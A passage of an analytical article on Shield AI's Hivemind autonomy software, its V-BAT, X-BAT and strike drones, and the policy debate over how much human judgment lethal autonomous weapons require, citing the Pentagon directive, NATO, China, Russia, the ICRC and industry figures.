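The 90 days ended in early September. No new directive had become public by early December, and no published source shows whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released. It is therefore unclear whether the standard of human judgment has survived. The 30-day rule in the 2024 act should ensure that the defence committees learn of any change, but it does not require anyone to tell the public.

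Tseng dismissed a change in the American position as "a crazy hypothetical". Less than two years later, the president ordered a rewrite of the policy behind that position. The new version may keep the old standard, but a change is now a realistic possibility.

### Palmer Luckey and the landmine

The claim that no one wants such weapons was never literally true. In an Ipsos poll of people in 28 countries, conducted for opponents of these weapons around the end of 2020, 21% favoured using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 61% were opposed. Within days of Tseng's interview, Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Shield AI's competitor Anduril, publicly defended weapons that choose their targets.

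In October 2024, TechCrunch reported remarks that Luckey made at Pepperdine University in California. Luckey said that America's adversaries like to ask whether everyone can agree that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. He thought this was a good soundbite but a poor moral test. He gave the counterexample of a landmine, which cannot distinguish a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. Armies have used mines for generations, and a mine goes off without anyone deciding to kill the particular person who triggers it. Luckey sees nothing moral about keeping a weapon stupid if it is going to act without a human anyway.

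He made a broader version of the argument in an April 2025 TED talk, saying that mass-produced autonomous weapons could help deter China from invading Taiwan. He also said that a country gains no moral high ground by fighting with inferior technology just so it can say a robot never decides who dies.

Landmines have killed people without a human choosing the victims. Oddly, the Department of Defense excludes mines from Directive 3000.09, which requires senior approval for a drone that hunts on its own. The drone needs that approval even if it can recognise a tank, while a mine, which cannot recognise anything, is exempt.

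But the comparison shows only that a discriminating weapon is better than an indiscriminate one. Often the realistic alternative to an autonomous drone is a drone whose operator looks at the target first, or no attack at all. Many people who object to autonomous weapons also object to mines, and most countries have joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines. A drone can also travel and search, so it may reach people a mine in a marked field never would. Luckey's argument is strongest where jamming prevents an operator from controlling the drone and the army would otherwise use a cruder weapon.

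Luckey's meaning is also uncertain. An Anduril spokeswoman told TechCrunch that he did not mean robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, and that he was concerned about bad people using bad AI. Trae Stephens, another co-founder, had earlier said that an accountable person should be in the loop for lethal decisions. The spokeswoman said this did not conflict with Luckey's view because Stephens meant that someone must be accountable, not that a human must always make the decision. Under that standard, a commander could be accountable for a strike on a target they had never seen.

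Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and invested in Anduril, objected to treating the question as yes-or-no. In September 2024 he imagined a war in which China uses AI weapons freely while Americans must press a button for every shot, and warned that a simple rule written by inexperienced staff could lose the battle. He later told TechCrunch that elected officials, not companies, should set the policy. He and Luckey did not rule out letting machines select targets, which Tseng had said nobody wanted, though neither asked for weapons free of all human responsibility.

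Some of Shield AI's customers may want such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that his country needed "maximum automation".

### NATO, China and Russia

Tseng has also attributed his position to NATO and to America's adversaries. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI are less definite. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not require a person to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon with a responsible commander and a working off switch could comply.

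In 2022, a group of European countries including France and Germany proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Their proposal would still permit a weapon that finds its own targets within limits set by a commander.

China's position sounds closer to Tseng's. In 2018 its diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. However, China defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. The weapons it describes allow no human intervention during the whole mission, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what their makers expected. Few armies would want such weapons. In a 2022 paper, China accepted highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control, by which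 it meant that people can suspend them at any time.

Russia's position lends less support to Tseng's claim. Its diplomats accept that human control matters but say each state should choose its form, and they argue that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary. At a UN debate in 2023, a Russian representative said that many delegations put human control first and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If that is correct, Russia already uses a weapon close to the kind Tseng said no one wanted.

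Votes at the UN also show how far governments are from agreement. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly voted by 156 to 5 to continue the Geneva talks and complete the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States, which had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, voted against, as did Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. A government can oppose a treaty process without wanting machines to kill unsupervised, and most NATO members voted in favour. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so any participating government that voted no can block an agreement there.

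## How much a human decides once the weapon is in use

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a human should be responsible for lethal force. Critics mainly object that a person can be responsible for a weapon without having judged the particular killing. Suppose that at two o'clock a commander authorises a drone to attack military lorries on a road with no civilians on it. By three, a column of refugees has caught up with the lorries. The commander's decision was reasonable when it was made, but nobody decides whether the attack should still go ahead.

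The 2021 position on autonomous weapons of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, centres on the concern that the person who launches such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control". DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should adopt the same standard.

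The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and setting, and require that a person can supervise them and step in.

### Civilians, blame and over-trust

Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* describes a hypothetical scene in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier might recognise the game and the mother's fear, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

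Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws on experience to make a similar case. *We Shot the Wrong People* argues that software cannot supply the judgment that close ground combat demands, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. But Ramos also describes a human error in Afghanistan in 2009. Snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all pointed to the same conclusion, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. It hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. The objection therefore applies less to a jet that shoots at other aircraft than to a drone searching a town.

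Tseng responds to concerns about civilians by pointing to the care that American forces take over each strike. He acknowledged to Masters of Scale that the US military has made mistakes, but said its successes outnumber them 1,000 to one. He was describing strikes that teams of analysts had examined, so his experience provides little evidence about strikes that nobody examines beforehand.

Critics also worry that nobody will answer for a wrongful death. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic point out that commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This rule is hard to apply to a machine, which cannot commit a crime. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult in the United States, where the law often protects military contractors. Carlson answers that the legal duties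 stay with whoever uses the weapon. This is convincing when a commander launches recklessly, but less so when the commander followed the training and the software failed in an unforeseen way.

Operators can trust a weapon system too much even when they approve each shot. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Lieber Institute analysis describes Anduril's Lattice software, like Hivemind, as proposing actions and leaving lethal decisions to people. This design helps only if operators have the time and information to reject a bad proposal.

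In *Fifth-gen capability without the cost*, a promotional Shephard Media article from July 2026, Shield AI's Armor Harris says the company puts its software into simulators so that pilots can "become comfortable with this autonomous wingman". Such training could make pilots less likely to trust the software too much if it also showed them how the software fails.

These criticisms concern autonomous weapons in general. Criticisms that name Shield AI are fewer and less well supported. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Shield AI's Hivemind AI Enables Autonomous Strike Drones Used in Conflict Zones* (2026), lists the company's strike software as an "AI hazard", meaning a credible risk of future harm. But an AI wrote the explanation, the OECD does not treat it as an official view, and the entry records no actual harm. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), Tseng's remarks about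 the V-BAT drone conflict with a deal to arm it.

### Hivemind in attack drones

Hivemind already flies weapons in combat. In September 2025 the head of Shield AI's Ukrainian business told Janes (2025) that V-BAT was passing targeting data to a Ukrainian strike drone, and that the strike drone was also due to carry Hivemind. In the July 2026 article, Harris said that Hivemind had flown one-way attack missions in Ukraine. He said it could direct aircraft at one target from several directions, and that recognition algorithms helped it "select the targets" while a person "on the loop" monitored it.

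Harris's statement that software selects the target is the company's plainest public statement on the subject. If he meant it literally, the weapon fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. But he may have meant only that the algorithms lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

Harris did not say whether the person monitoring the drone can stop it when communications are jammed. Without any link, that person cannot see what the drone has found or call it off. Shield AI told War on the Rocks that Ukraine had forced it to design for "zero dependency on connectivity", so its aircraft should keep flying without a link. It is not publicly known whether an attack drone would also strike.

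In June, Shield AI (2026) described a stricter arrangement when it announced a test in Segovia, Spain, with the Hornet, an interceptor drone made by the European company Destinus. The Hornet received new targets in flight and carried out its final attack manoeuvre "on operator command". A jammed drone cannot attack if that command has to arrive just before the strike, but if the operator can give it much earlier, the drone could attack when nobody is able to cancel the strike. The next phase pairs V-BAT with several Destinus Ruta strike drones in Ukraine, and Shield AI has not said whether the Rutas will need the same command.

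According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the website Defence Blog, a V-BAT drone in Oklahoma relayed the operator's orders to Hornets whose direct link was being jammed. Such a relay could let a person call off a strike, at least until the enemy jams the relay drone or shoots it down. Hivemind also reportedly redistributed targets among the drones without human involvement. If it only divided up a list that people had approved, people still chose the targets. The report does not make clear whether Hivemind could also add targets, in which case people would not have chosen them all.

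The Pentagon has chosen Hivemind for its own cheap one-way attack drone, LUCAS. Shield AI wrote in its announcement, which ASDNews (2026) republished in May, that "humans remain in control of strike decisions" while the software handles "navigation, coordination, and execution". The company also described Hivemind there as letting aircraft decide and act "without human intervention". A month later, in the Hornet announcement, it replaced that phrase with "within operator-defined parameters under established command authority". The newer wording is more careful, but it would also cover a weapon that chooses targets under conditions set in advance.

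The announcement does not specify who picks each LUCAS target or what happens if the drones are jammed. Shield AI planned an autumn demonstration of one operator commanding a swarm, but does not appear to have published a result. If the drones choose their own targets, they will need both of the Pentagon's senior reviews.

#### What a 75% hit rate shows

Ryan Tseng said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026) that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. The figure comes from company data, and the number of strikes does not appear to be public. Its precision depends on that number, since 15 hits in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 91%, and 300 in 400 with about 70% to 79%. It is also unclear whether the company counts drones that the enemy shot down on the way, or how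 often similar munitions hit without Hivemind.

The critics want to know how often the target is legitimate. Even a well-documented hit rate would not show this, because it measures how often a munition reaches its target, and a drone that hit a school bus it had mistaken for a troop carrier could count as a success.

Brandon Tseng responds to doubts about reliability by pointing to certification. He told Masters of Scale that Shield AI had to prove "with high assurance" that its software could fly the US Air Force's F-16s. That is a serious test of flying, but recognising targets is a different problem, because an enemy will disguise vehicles and park them among civilian ones. The most useful evidence would be the rate of false identifications in those conditions, which Shield AI does not appear to have published.

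### A missile for V-BAT

The V-BAT drone has so far found targets for other people to attack. Shield AI told Fortune (2025) that the drones had flown more than 35 missions in Ukraine that year and identified more than 200 Russian targets. That is about six per mission, few enough for people to examine each target before firing.

Rogoway reports in *MQ-35 V-BAT's Capabilities Grow, Micro Guided Munitions Coming Next Year* that Shield AI has been planning to arm the drone since at least 2025. DroneXL reports that the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 will supply six-pound guided missiles. Tseng had told Business Insider that experienced militaries do not ask for an armed V-BAT because they already know how to pass targets to other weapons. That statement is compatible with the missile deal if less experienced customers want the missiles, but the deal weakens the suggestion that V-BAT does not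 need them.

Neither company appears to have said publicly who would select the missile's target, or whether anyone could stop an attack while V-BAT was jammed. In the simplest design, the operator chooses a target on the video feed and orders the shot. Jamming would then prevent the launch, so a person would still decide on every shot. A customer who wanted V-BAT to fire while jammed would need software that recognises the target, or at least confirms one a person had chosen earlier.

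Arming V-BAT also removes a handover. When the drone is used only for surveillance, a separate crew has to receive its information and decide whether to fire, which gives someone else a chance to notice a mistake. With the missile on board, one operator could do both jobs.

### The X-BAT combat aircraft

X-BAT is a much larger weapon. It can carry a 2,000-pound-class bomb or missile in each internal bay and fight up to 1,000 nautical miles from its launch point, according to GE Aerospace, which supplies the engine. Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* reported that Shield AI planned a first flight before the end of 2026, so any account of how X-BAT will attack describes a plan.

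In Aviation Week's *Shield AI Distances X-Bat From CCA Market Segment*, the aircraft finds and destroys targets itself, but a human gives the final command to fire. The offensive scenario that Harris described to TWZ in 2025 involved less human control, because the aircraft would already have authority to attack whatever matched its orders. In both accounts, a person selects the target if the order names a particular ship. If the order names only a type of ship, the software selects which one to attack.

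Shield AI has not said publicly whether X-BAT could fire after losing contact. It could not if a human had to give a final command, but it might be able to if authority were granted before take-off. At about 500 knots, the aircraft would take two hours to fly 1,000 nautical miles, so a commander who lost contact soon after launch would be relying on information about who was near the target that was two hours old by the time the aircraft arrived.

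Harris also promotes X-BAT as not needing the crewed "quarterback" jet that directs other drones of its kind. A pilot in that jet might have kept a short-range link working when longer ones failed. According to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026*, several X-BATs can work as a team under one operator while Hivemind assigns their roles. This leaves the operator less time for each aircraft.

Tseng's general reply is that these systems do only what humans allow. This is a good answer to people who fear that a drone will rebel. Critics worry instead that a drone will misapply the permission it has, so they care how much that permission covers and whether anyone can withdraw it.

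### One person and a million drones

CSIS estimates that hitting one target in Ukraine with one small attack drone currently takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to engage. At that rate, a million drones flying at once would need three to six million people.

Tseng has predicted million-drone forces, and he is also credited with saying that one person could command a million drones. The original source of that claim is unclear, but it is an extreme version of the idea behind the software Shield AI sells, which lets one operator direct many aircraft.

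Suppose that person has to approve every target and spends ten seconds on each. A million approvals would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days without a break. Most drones in such a force would be scouting, relaying signals or waiting, so suppose only 1% need an approval. Those 10,000 decisions would still take about 28 hours of continuous work. Ten seconds is also very little time to check for civilians, and far less than the analysts Tseng remembers would have needed.

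One person therefore cannot approve each target for a force that size at the speed of a battle, but a larger staff could. Finishing within an hour would take about 28 people for the 10,000 approvals and about 2,800 for the full million. Both numbers are small compared with the millions of people who would otherwise fly the drones. An army could let one commander direct the whole force while a separate staff approved the strikes, provided the drones could reach that staff by radio. Jamming is the harder obstacle, because adding staff does not restore the radio link they need to see the targets.

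Tseng's near-term forecast is far more modest. He told Taylor (2026), in *Shield AI president*, that he expects swarms of 20 to 100 aircraft to become normal within five years. At ten seconds each, 20 approvals take a little over three minutes and 100 take about 17 minutes. One operator might manage that if the targets appeared gradually, but a swarm that attacks all at once would need several operators or a decision made in advance. Experts quoted by Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected faster machines to reduce people to supervisory roles, especially with swarms.

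However many drones there are, a commander can still set the conditions for attack in advance. A single decision can order a million drones to attack only warships in a certain stretch of sea before midnight. Whether that decision is an adequate human judgment depends on how narrow the conditions are, how reliably the software applies them and how quickly the situation changes. Setting conditions in advance might be acceptable in open sea with no civilian shipping, but almost certainly not in a city.

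More strikes also mean more mistakes. If the software wrongly identified one target in 1,000, then 10,000 strikes would include about ten on the wrong target. A person approving strikes one by one might notice a pattern after the first few mistakes and halt the rest, but drones out of contact would all keep striking with the same fault.

### Customers abroad

Directive 3000.09 does not bind the foreign customers who provide most of Shield AI's revenue. If the software allowed it, a foreign army could buy a system that the company had demonstrated with an operator approving each strike, then use it under looser rules.

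Shield AI may never find out how much a human decided, since customers can withhold mission data. Tseng wants the data because it improves the product. Without it, the company would find it harder to discover that its software had misidentified a target, or to know whether a hit rate from real conflicts included the failures. Bob Safian, who interviewed Tseng for Masters of Scale, said that Israel had used the company's technology in Gaza. Tseng did not dispute this, but the conversation did not establish which product Israel had used or how.

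Tseng replies that the State Department governs these exports. He accepts that not every buyer shares American values, laws or systems of justice, but argues that it is better for them to align with the United States, which can influence them over time, than with China, Iran or Russia. Export control is a check on who gets the technology, because the government can refuse a sale or attach conditions. It is a much weaker check on a particular strike, because American officials are not usually present when a foreign operator decides to fire.

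Shield AI has even less control when it partners with other manufacturers. After the Segovia test, Destinus's chief technology officer, Tim Moser, said that his company could add outside software "without surrendering system design authority". Destinus therefore keeps control of the weapon's design, and Shield AI's view that a human must decide would bind Destinus and its customers only if the contract or the software enforced it. Shield AI does not appear to have published any such terms.
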